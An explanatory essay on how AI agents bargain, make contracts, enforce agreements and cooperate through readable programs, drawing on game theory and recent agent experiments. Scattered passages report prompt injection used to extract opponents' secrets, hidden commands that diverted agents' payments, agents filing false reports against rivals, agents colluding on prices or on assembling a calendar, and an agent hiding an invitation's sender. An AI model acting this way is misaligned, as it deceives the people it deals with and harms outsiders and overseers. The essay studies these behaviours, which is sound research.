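If A had kept its utilities private, B would have had to consider that A might refuse 90 days. Suppose B puts the chance of refusal at *r*, and A would certainly accept 30 days. Demanding 90 days is then worth 6(1 − *r*) to B, and offering 30 days is worth 4, so B makes the demand only if *r* is below one third. A's privacy therefore protects it if *r* is higher.

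Disclosure also shows the other side which threats would work. Suppose A declares how much it fears a leak, and B still holds an earlier batch of records. B threatens to leak them if the talks fail. The leak would harm A by 6 and B not at all. A's fallback is now −6, so its gains from the three options rise to 12, 10 and 7. The products become 12, 40 and 42, and Nash's rule picks 90 days. The rule gives A less when its fallback is weaker, whether because of A's circumstances or because of a threat.

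A could respond by disclosing less. When there are several issues, it can usually say which one matters most without revealing the least it would accept. If A says it cares most about deletion and B says it cares most about having longer to finish the work, they know enough to agree that A will extend the deadline and B will delete at once.

Sharing reasons can help too. Edelman and colleagues point out that groups with opposite views on free speech and content moderation can debate their reasons and perhaps reconcile them. If A says it fears leaks and B says it needs to recheck its results, they might find a fourth option, in which B keeps an encrypted copy for 90 days and A holds the key. If that were worth 5 to each, both would prefer it to 30 days. But sharing a reason also reveals information that the other agent can exploit, as B did when it used A's fear of leaks to threaten it.

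A trusted mediator can receive both sets of utilities privately and announce only the result. B then can't use A's numbers to design a final offer or a threat, but B can still declare 0, 1 and 6, because the mediator can't check what 90 days is worth to B any better than A can. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit also applies to mediators.

The agents can also replace the mediator with cryptography. In secure multiparty computation, which grew out of Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s, they compute a result together from encrypted or scrambled inputs, and each learns only the result and whatever follows from it. Danish sugar-beet farmers used such a system in 2008 to trade production contracts without revealing their bids. A and B could run Nash's rule this way and learn only "30 days". They should run it only once, because otherwise B could work out A's utilities by trying different declarations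 and seeing how the answer changes.

### Bargains over moral values

People who disagree about right and wrong can sometimes still trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each gives up something small for a result they value much more.

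The parties can make a deal even when they hold opposite views on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they instead give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could still redirect $1,000 to match Rebecca's and give the other $9,000 to his campaign.

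Every moral trade starts from a default, which is what the parties would do without the trade. When no single option improves on the default for both, Ord suggests flipping a weighted coin or making a side payment, such as a donation to the other person's favourite charity.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. One kind is factual trust, which is confidence that the other side is keeping the deal. Victoria can't watch what Paul eats, but they could put money in escrow and forfeit it for cheating. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, an agent should break its side of a deal if nobody could enforce it and the agent's reputation wouldn't suffer. An agent with a firm rule against breaking promises is therefore a better trading partner.

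Counterfactual trust means confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was already about to give up meat, Victoria gets nothing for her donation. Ord doesn't think contract law helps here, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between friends or people of known character.

Strangers' agents are in a worse position, because an agent that expects others to pay it for behaving well has a reason to say it will otherwise behave badly. B could declare that it keeps all records forever unless somebody pays it to delete them. Rebecca could announce a bigger donation than she had planned so that Christopher would redirect more of his. Like inventing a rival offer, these declarations misstate what would happen without a deal.

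Voters have had some success with moral trade between strangers. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let people in different states swap votes, and thousands made offers. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to opposing parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades took place, presumably over legal questions.

### Merging values by strength

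A more radical proposal is for the agents to merge into one instead of bargaining. LessWrong, a discussion site, describes "values handshakes" as a form of trade between superintelligences and quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander. In it, a human-made AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an alien AI wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war.

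Alexander argues that two AIs, one pursuing paperclips and the other thumbtacks, would have strong reasons not to fight. War uses up resources, could leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might lead the loser to destroy everything. The AIs could divide the universe by treaty or, if they trusted each other, rewrite themselves into a single new AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

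Two AIs can both do better by merging than by dividing resources between them. Suppose one AI makes paperclips, the other makes thumbtacks, and there are two regions of equal size. The first region can produce 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and the second can produce 1 of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI gets 60% of each region, the thumbtack AI gets 40%, and they don't trade, they make 1.8 units of paperclips and 1.2 of thumbtacks. A merged AI would use each region for what it produces best and make 2 units of each. It would also deal with outsiders as a single agent.

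The "60–40 mix" needs a more exact definition. If the new AI maximised 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks, and every resource were equally good for making both, it would make only paperclips. If it maximised paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4, a weighted version of Nash's product, it would divide its resources 60–40. *The Hour I First Believed*, a wiki page about Alexander's essay, quotes a related suggestion that agents who know each other's source code could adopt one compromise set of preferences, and that those preferences might not amount to maximising expected utility.

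The argument depends most heavily on trust. Each AI has to verify at least three things:

- **The odds.** Each gains a larger share by looking stronger, just as B gains by inventing a rival offer.
- **The new AI.** Each has to be sure that the agreed program will pursue the agreed mix, including in situations that nobody has tested.
- **The other's surrender.** An AI that keeps a hidden copy of itself could wait for the other to rewrite itself and then take everything.

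We can estimate how much trust the last point requires. Let *d* be the chance that the other AI cheats, leaving its victim with nothing, and let *L* be the share of the universe that a war would destroy. On average, the paperclip AI gets 0.6(1 − *d*) from the handshake and 0.6(1 − *L*) from the war. It should merge only if *d* is less than *L*, and the same holds for the thumbtack AI. If a war would destroy 10% of the universe, each AI has to be more than 90% sure that the other won't cheat.

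An AI with that much evidence about its rival could probably also rely on an ordinary treaty and carry it out in stages to limit the damage from an early betrayal. The handshake's advantage over a treaty would come later, once the old AIs are gone and neither can break the agreement.

Today's agents are nowhere near able to do this, because they generally don't control their own weights and nobody can reliably read a model's values from its weights. The principals of A and B could more modestly appoint one agent to run the joint project, with instructions that both principals have read. They would still need evidence that the agent they approved is the one doing the work.

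### How language models negotiate

Recent experiments let language models bargain in ordinary language, without a program to pick the result. The largest was a competition led by MIT researchers and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, and negotiated about 120,000 times over a chair, a tenancy or a job.

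The results show that an agent can gain a lot by learning its opponents' private positions. The agent that claimed the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their positions and strategies. When an opponent offered less than it had revealed it could, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" But its opponents' ratings of their experience with it put it in the bottom 4% on that measure and ruined its overall score.

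The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation. It worked out its goals, its acceptable prices and when to walk away, and it had safeguards to keep this analysis from opponents. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, ranking in the 99th percentile for the total value of its deals and the 93rd for its own share.

Agents with warm instructions reached more deals than colder agents, and in the tenancy and job negotiations they earned more points overall. However, they claimed less value from the deals they reached. Dominant agents claimed more from their deals but created less value for the two sides together.

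All the agents in that competition used the same model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one side has a better model. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. They had $100 each to spend, and no human approved individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

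People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. So a principal's satisfaction is a poor test of whether its agent negotiates well. Having different models negotiate over the same items and comparing the prices, as Anthropic did, is a better test.

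In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This seems to conflict with the advantage dominant agents had in the MIT competition, but Project Deal was much smaller and might have missed a modest effect.

In a larger market, an agent also has to choose whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors. The researchers measured the total value of the purchases to the customers, minus the prices paid. When the customers' agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

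The agents did worse with an ordinary search tool, and worse still when it returned longer lists of results. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, the value fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

The agents also favoured whichever offer arrived first, choosing it 60–100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. A business in such a market gains more from replying quickly than from improving its terms.

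Some businesses in the experiment also used manipulative descriptions, with hidden commands, false awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals. Hidden commands often diverted all payments to the manipulative business when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The two open models also paid more to businesses with false awards and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt, but in some tests it accepted the first offer every time, so a model that resists manipulation may still fail to compare offers. A could guard against this with a rule in ordinary code that blocks any acceptance until several offers have arrived or a deadline has passed.

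## Binding the agreement with contracts and penalties

Suppose agents A and B agree that B may keep the client records for 30 days. If B's values are incompatible with A's, the agreement alone doesn't remove B's reason to sell the records, but a contract can if its penalty would leave B worse off for selling. A then needs to know less about B's values, because it can work out what B will do under that penalty.

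### A deposit

Before A gives access, B lodges a deposit *D* with a third party. B loses the deposit if a sale comes to light, which happens with probability *q*, and otherwise gets it back. An incompatible B can expect:

Keeping the records confidential: 4

Selling them: 8 − *qD*

It keeps the rule if *qD* is more than 4. If half of all sales come to light, the deposit has to exceed 8.

A deposit that works is worth more to A than perfect knowledge of B's type. With the deposit, both types keep the rule, so A can admit everyone and get 4 at every meeting. Knowing B's type without a deposit would get A an average of 2 per meeting.

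The deposit has to grow quickly as detection gets harder. If only one sale in a hundred is detected, B has to deposit more than 400 for a job worth 4 to it. A fixed deposit also stops deterring B if a buyer offers enough. If B could get 20 from selling, *qD* would have to exceed 16, and A usually can't see what buyers are offering.

False accusations put an upper limit on the deposit. If *f* is the chance that an honest B loses its deposit by mistake, keeping the rule is worth 4 − *fD*, so B takes the job only if *D* is below 4/*f*. An incompatible B keeps the rule only if *D* is above 4/(*q* − *f*). Both conditions can hold only if *q* is more than twice *f*. If *f* is 0.05, any deposit between about 9 and 80 works when *q* is 0.5, but none works when *q* is 0.1. A also shouldn't be the judge if it receives the forfeited money, since it would gain by accusing every B.

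B can escape a penalty it has only promised to pay by changing its name, but it can't escape losing a deposit it has already lodged. B can also keep a copy of the records and sell it after the deposit is returned, so the third party has to hold the deposit until the records are no longer worth much to a buyer.

### The next job as a deposit

If A and B expect to deal again, B's future income can do the same work. Suppose A always discovers a sale and then never deals with B again. Let δ be how much weight B gives the next round compared with the present one, including the chance that there won't be a next round. Keeping the rule is worth

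4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ),

while selling is worth 8 once. An incompatible B keeps the rule if δ is at least ½. If A discovers a sale only with probability *q*, δ has to be at least 1/(1 + *q*).

| Chance that a sale comes to light | Deposit must exceed | Or B must weigh the next round at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 or more |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.67 or more |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.91 or more |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.99 or more |

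One large gain can outweigh the whole relationship. If δ is 0.9, the present job and all future work with A are together worth 40 to B, so B would sell to anyone who offered more than 40. A known end date also prevents cooperation. B would sell in the last round, so A would decline that round. B would then have nothing to lose by selling in the round before, so A would decline that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

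Disposable identities are the most damaging problem. If B can return at once under a new name, it can get 8 in every round instead of 4, so it won't be deterred at any value of δ. A could make newcomers wait. When δ is 0.9, a two-round wait is enough to make selling and returning unprofitable, but every compatible newcomer also loses 19% of what the relationship would have been worth.

### Contracts between programs

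Computer scientists have used contracts to organise agents for over 40 years, though at first the agents had no reason to cheat. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a program with a task to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement stating who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Other programs bid, and the manager awards the contract. In the paper's example, managers with plenty of computing power look for sensors to help map vehicle traffic. A sensor node bids by listing its position and its three sensors, and the manager tells it to use two of them.

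Bids in Contract Net are binding only because the programmer wrote the nodes that way. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again. The manager can also cancel a contract at any time without paying for work already done. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) points out that this was acceptable because the contractor placed no value on its lost effort. An agent working for a different principal than the manager does would count that effort as a loss.

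Their own proposal lets either side leave a contract by paying a price set in advance. Suppose A pays B 5 for a job that is worth 8 to A and normally costs B 3. There is a one-in-four chance that B's equipment will fail, which would raise B's cost to 27. If B can't withdraw, its average cost is 9, which is more than the job is worth to A, so no fee for the job suits them both. If B can withdraw by paying A 2, without having to prove that the equipment failed, it does the job when the equipment works and pays when it doesn't. B then gains 1 on average and A gains 2.75.

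An agent that wants to leave a contract may wait, hoping that its partner will leave first and pay the penalty. Some contracts therefore continue even though both sides would rather end them. Sandholm and Lesser prove that the option to withdraw can still raise both sides' expected payoffs and allow deals that are impossible when neither side may leave.

A price for withdrawal works well for a duty such as finishing the work on time, but poorly for confidentiality. If B could pay 3 to be released from the confidentiality rule, an incompatible B would pay, sell the records and end up with 5 instead of 4.

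Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, gave agents a public way to record who owes what. A commitment consists of a debtor, a creditor, a condition that the debtor must bring about for the creditor, and a context group whose norms apply and which settles disputes. The parties or the group can create a commitment, discharge it, cancel it, release the debtor, delegate the duty to another debtor, or assign the claim to another creditor. Singh considers the rules for cancelling a commitment as important as the condition itself.

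Later work, such as *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, makes the duty conditional:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor owes the consequent once the antecedent holds. In the records example, the commitment could be C(B, A, access, confidentiality). Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, uses the example of a buyer and a seller. The buyer's commitment to pay becomes unconditional when the seller delivers the goods. Payment satisfies the commitment, and if the buyer never pays after delivery, the commitment is violated. If the seller never delivers and the buyer never pays, it expires.

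This avoids the difficulty with FIPA's definitions, which depended on what the sender believed. An observer doesn't need to know B's beliefs to check whether B sold the records, as long as the observer can see any sale. Confidentiality is harder to confirm than a payment because no single event satisfies it, and B has to maintain it until an agreed end date.

Electronic institutions go further and control what agents can do. Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and colleagues in Barcelona developed them from the late 1990s, using a fish auction as their model. Every agent that enters has a role, and all its messages pass through a program called a governor, which blocks any that the rules don't allow at that stage. Such an institution could withhold A's records until B had paid its deposit. It couldn't block a sale that B made outside the institution, so the rule against selling would still need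 penalties.

### Contracts among learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts among agents that learn by trial and error and care only about their own reward. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and any other agent can veto it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects has to pay the other 1.5:

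| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

Without the contract, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract makes cooperating the better choice for each agent, and both prefer to sign because they expect a payoff of −1 with it and −2 without it.

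The agents also played more complicated games. In one, they eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but get no reward for cleaning it. A contract lets some agents give others reward for cleaning. With two, four and eight agents, contracts produced more total reward than training the agents separately, except in a game where two agents had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

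Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium of a certain standard kind gives the highest possible total reward. The proof requires that only one agent propose contracts, and that agent keeps the whole gain while the others do no better than if they had refused. It also assumes that payments happen automatically, so no agent can break a contract and, in terms of the deposit, *q* is always 1.

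### Contracts, mediators and reputations compared

Language-model agents can read and write contracts in plain English, which made a broader comparison possible. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. They told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played a game only once, with no contract or other mechanism to encourage cooperation, all except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected.

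They then tried several remedies. In the contract version, each model proposed a set of payments, the models voted, and the winning proposal took effect if every player accepted it. In the mediation version, players could hand their decision to a program whose plan was public. For example, the program might cooperate for everyone if all players delegated, and defect for those who delegated if anyone didn't. Under such a plan, players can delegate without exposing themselves to exploitation.

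In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | Not measured |
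| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements except "nothing added" can sustain cooperation among selfish players. Mediation did worse than contracts at first, largely because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate. Reputation did badly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one with no history. They also cooperated slightly more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the calculation with δ predicts.

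A should therefore prefer a contract to relying on B's concern for its reputation, at least if B runs on a model like these. But Tewolde and colleagues' contracts were as unbreakable as those in the earlier work, because a program tracked every move and transferred the points. The models also differed in how well they wrote contracts. In the trust game, the closest of the four to the records example, Claude's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models.

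### Agents that report each other

Outside such games, someone has to notice a breach. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another to a platform that could remove them. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished a shared lake, under rules adapted from real policies such as Meta's advertising standards. Half of the agents were bad. Some had instructions to win at all costs, and others ran on a model fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

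At first the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often and also filed false reports to get rid of competitors, even when nothing in their training or instructions had suggested it. In the marketing and chatbot tests, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing test, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing hurts everyone who shares the lake.

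Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. The scores below measure how well each version separated rule-breakers from rule-followers. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The middle columns are for fine-tuned bad agents.

| What the platform does with a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
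| Has a small language model check it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Gives it weight according to the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that had instructions to abuse the system, but it also punished honest mistakes. The versions that use records avoid this. With *v* accurate reports and *n* false ones, a reporter's reliability in the simpler version is

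(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *n*).

Without growing penalties, an agent with four accurate reports and four false ones scores 0.55, so it can keep mixing lies with true reports. With growing penalties, the first false report might count three times as much as an accurate one, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on. The same agent then scores 0.16, and the platform mostly ignores it.

The scores are roughly the chance of removing a rule-breaker divided by the chance of removing a rule-follower. For a deposit to work in the records example, *q* had to be more than twice *f*, which corresponds to a score of about 2. The version with growing penalties scored above that in eight of the 12 tests, and immediate removal did so in two. This comparison is rough, and peer reports would probably help A less than the scores suggest, because other agents can see a misleading advertisement but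 can't see B sell a file.

Chugh and colleagues propose that agents keep signed, tamper-evident records of their conversations for institutions to inspect after something goes wrong. An institution could then revoke an offender's access, and other agents' software would refuse the offender's messages. Like the receipts in Agent Trust Negotiation, these records would prove what B promised but wouldn't reveal a sale B arranged elsewhere.

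### Where the terms run out

Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why no contract can list everything that might happen. A principal doesn't know every possible future event, the combinations of events multiply too fast to write down, and sometimes only one side can see whether an event has occurred, so that side can lie about it.

Even an obvious gap in the instructions can cause trouble. In another of Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments, one teaching assistant's agent tried to prevent a staff meeting by answering promptly and making excuses. The instructions didn't state how many people had to attend or who could postpone. When the professor's agent ran on GPT-5.4, it often booked the meeting, then cancelled it after the other agent objected. When it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, it often booked nothing and waited for the professor to decide. Chugh and colleagues suggest writing such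 terms into a formal contract, which programs can test in advance for whether one agent could block progress. That would close this gap, but a program can only test for gaps that somebody has already thought of.

In the records example, B might train a model on the records and sell that. Suppose the deposit deters every act that the contract covers. Let *g* be the chance that B finds a way to profit that the contract doesn't cover, with the same payoffs as a sale. A compatible B won't use it and an incompatible B will. Since half of all Bs are compatible, A's estimate that B will behave is

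*p* = 1 − 0.5*g*,

and A can expect 10*p* − 6 = 4 − 5*g* from giving access. What A should do depends on *g*:

- **Below 0.4:** A should admit even a B that it knows is incompatible, so it has no use for information about B's values.
- **Between 0.4 and 0.8:** A should still admit a stranger, but it would do better if it could tell the types apart. When *g* is 0.6, admitting everyone is worth 1 on average, and admitting only compatible Bs is worth 2.
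- **Above 0.8:** A should turn strangers away, as it would without a contract.

Values therefore matter most in long, open-ended work, where *g* is likely to be high. A decent contract could make values almost irrelevant for a single well-defined job.

A can lower *g* by using broader terms, such as a ban on any use that a client would object to, but somebody then has to decide which uses those are. Courts decide such questions for people, and the context group decides them in Singh's commitments. Broad terms also make mistaken judgements more likely, which raises *f* and reduces the deposit that an honest B will accept.

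### Who pays and who may sign

Software has no money of its own and isn't a legal person under current law, so a penalty has to fall on somebody else, normally the principal. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website's chatbot had given about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

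A principal that owns little can ignore a large penalty. If B's principal is a company with assets of 3, it can pay only 3 of a contractual penalty of 100. Even if every sale were discovered, that would be less than the 4 that B gains by selling. This is the main reason to ask for a deposit. An insurer or a richer parent company could also guarantee the payment, but it would first want evidence about B's conduct, and would face the same problem of checking B that A had.

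The contract also has to bind the principal. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted in nearly every US state, two programs can form a valid contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Whether a particular agent could commit its principal to particular terms is less certain. When a human agent exceeds their instructions, common-law courts generally hold the principal to the deal only if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe that the agent had authority. The agent's own claim to have authority isn't enough. Courts might well treat software similarly.

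A should check that B's principal has authorized B to make the specific promise. Permission to read data or arrange meetings doesn't include permission to risk money. If the principal has allowed B to commit up to 5 but the deposit has to exceed 8, B needs to ask the principal before signing. A signed record of the terms would then help A prove what the principal had accepted.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

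A contract that both agents like can be bad for everyone else. Suppose a buyer's offer raises B's gain from selling the records to 20. Selling would still harm A by 6, but B could pay A 11 to permit it. A would then get 5 and B would get 9, compared with 4 each if they kept the records confidential. The clients would lose their privacy without compensation. A perfectly enforced contract makes this deal easier because A and B can each rely on the other to carry it out.

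The same kind of contract can enforce price-fixing. If "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the fine of 1.5 in Christoffersen and colleagues' contract enforces a cartel just as well as it solves a prisoner's dilemma. Their theorem is about the total reward of the agents in the game, which doesn't include customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their own methods could support collusion. Ye and Steinhardt also cite an experiment in which pricing agents charged more than they would have in a competitive market.

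Groups of agents can also use entry rules to protect themselves from competition. A large deposit or a long wait for newcomers keeps out some cheats, but it also keeps out small, honest firms. Agents can file false reports for the same purpose. In rare cases, the bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's tests tried to get other agents to file reports too.

Collusion can be hard for any one victim to see. Chugh and colleagues had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about a different weekday, so that they could combine the answers into the professor's whole calendar. Each request looked ordinary, and the professor's agent gave away the professor's availability and the names of events in every run. In another test, a student asked an acquaintance's agent to invite a third person to a gathering and hide who was behind the invitation. Some GPT-5.4 agents did so, but Claude Opus 4.8,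 acting for the acquaintance, revealed the student's name.

Chugh and colleagues propose that independent monitors inspect the signed records, since a monitor can compare conversations that no single agent sees together. This would catch careless collusion, but agents that want to hide a deal could make it outside the recorded conversations.

Another safeguard in ordinary law is that courts won't enforce price-fixing agreements. A cartel member can therefore undercut the others without being sued for it, which has helped to break up many cartels. Automatic payments would let a cartel penalize that member without going to court, so a platform that enforces agents' contracts should refuse the kinds that a court would refuse. It could also require consent from the people a contract affects, such as the clients whose records A holds.

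Refusing to enforce such contracts won't be enough if the same agents meet repeatedly. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, repeated play produced a good deal of cooperation without any contract. Sellers' agents could learn to keep prices high in the same way, leaving no agreement for a platform to refuse or a monitor to find.

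## Letting each side read the other's decision procedure

Contracts need an outsider to detect breaches and penalize them. Agents A and B may be able to do without one if each can read the program that will make the other's decision. The program's text determines that decision, even if the agent has declared something different.

To see how this works, suppose that both agents are exposed. Each holds the other's client records, and each either keeps them confidential ("keeps") or sells them. A's payoff comes first:

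| | B keeps | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | −6, 8 |
| **A sells** | 8, −6 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by selling whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.

Now suppose that each principal submits a program instead of choosing directly. Each program receives the other's text and then outputs "keep" or "sell". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by submitting a different program.

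### Keeping faith with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) starts from the fact that a computer can both run a program and compare its text with another program's. In the records game, his program would keep if the other program's text were identical to its own, and sell otherwise.

If both principals submit this program, the texts match and each side gets 4. If B's principal submits anything else, A's program sells, and B gets at most 0. The same holds for A, so neither side gains by switching, even if neither cares about confidentiality.

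The rule resembles a secret handshake, but mimics can't exploit it because the signal is the whole program, and copying the program also copies its behaviour. If the rule checked only part of the text, a mimic could copy that part and still defect. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibria, described an early programming tournament to Filan (2026) in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

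Tennenholtz's rule fails when the programs differ in harmless ways. If B's developer adds a space or uses another programming language, both programs sell. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Two agents that can write code could agree on a text when they meet, but this gets harder when the program has to do more than make one choice.

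### Keeping faith on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than how its developer wrote it. FairBot keeps if it can prove that the other program will keep when facing it, and otherwise sells. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never keeps when the other side sells, so nobody can exploit it.

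When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This result is less obvious, since each program's decision seems to depend on the other's. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, at first expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

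The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "both programs keep":

1. A's code implies that if "B keeps" is provable, A keeps. B's code implies the same with the names exchanged.
2. A proof of P would prove both "A keeps" and "B keeps", so each program would find the proof it needs and keep.
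3. It therefore follows from the code that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. Both programs find a proof, and both keep.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which reads "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof of P, and by step 3, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true. This conclusion is S itself, so the system has proved S, and P follows.

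It matters whether a program looks for a proof that the other side will keep or a proof that it will sell. Suppose a program keeps unless it can prove that the other side will sell. Two copies of it both sell, by the same argument with "sell" in place of "keep", even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled an open problem by proving what happens when this program meets FairBot. In the records game, FairBot would sell and get 8, and the trusting program would keep and get −6.

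In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge instead looked for choices consistent with both programs' conditions. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several such choices or none. For example, if each program copies the other, both keeping and both selling are consistent.

FairBots can cooperate even if their developers used different programming languages or proof systems. No computer can search through every possible proof, so Critch limits the search to proofs below a certain length and shows that two FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. This search is still impractical because the number of possible proofs is enormous. Duclaux and colleagues had to work out their programs' behavior mathematically instead of running them.

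FairBot also keeps when it meets a program that always keeps, although it could get 8 by selling. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. Their alternative, PrudentBot, keeps only if it can also prove that the other program would sell when facing one that always sells. PrudentBot would therefore sell the records of any agent that keeps unconditionally. Compatible agents never sell, so if one publishes its program, PrudentBot can read that it will never retaliate. A compatible agent needs a response other than selling, such as refusing to exchange records.

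### Keeping faith after a simulation

A simpler idea is to run the other program and copy what it does, but if both programs do this, each runs the other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with a program that has a small probability of cooperating outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to itself and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

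When two of these programs meet, A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, and so on. Each run has a chance *e* of ending the chain by keeping, and every earlier run in the chain copies that choice. Both sides therefore keep, and each chain takes an average of 1/*e* runs.

Now suppose B submits a program that always sells. A's program keeps with probability *e* and otherwise copies the sale, so B can expect

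8*e* + 0(1 − *e*) = 8*e*.

B would get 4 by keeping, so selling doesn't pay if *e* is below 0.5. Selling only some of the time doesn't help B either. The choice of *e* is a trade-off between computing time and protection:

| *e* | Average runs in a chain | Always selling earns B | A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
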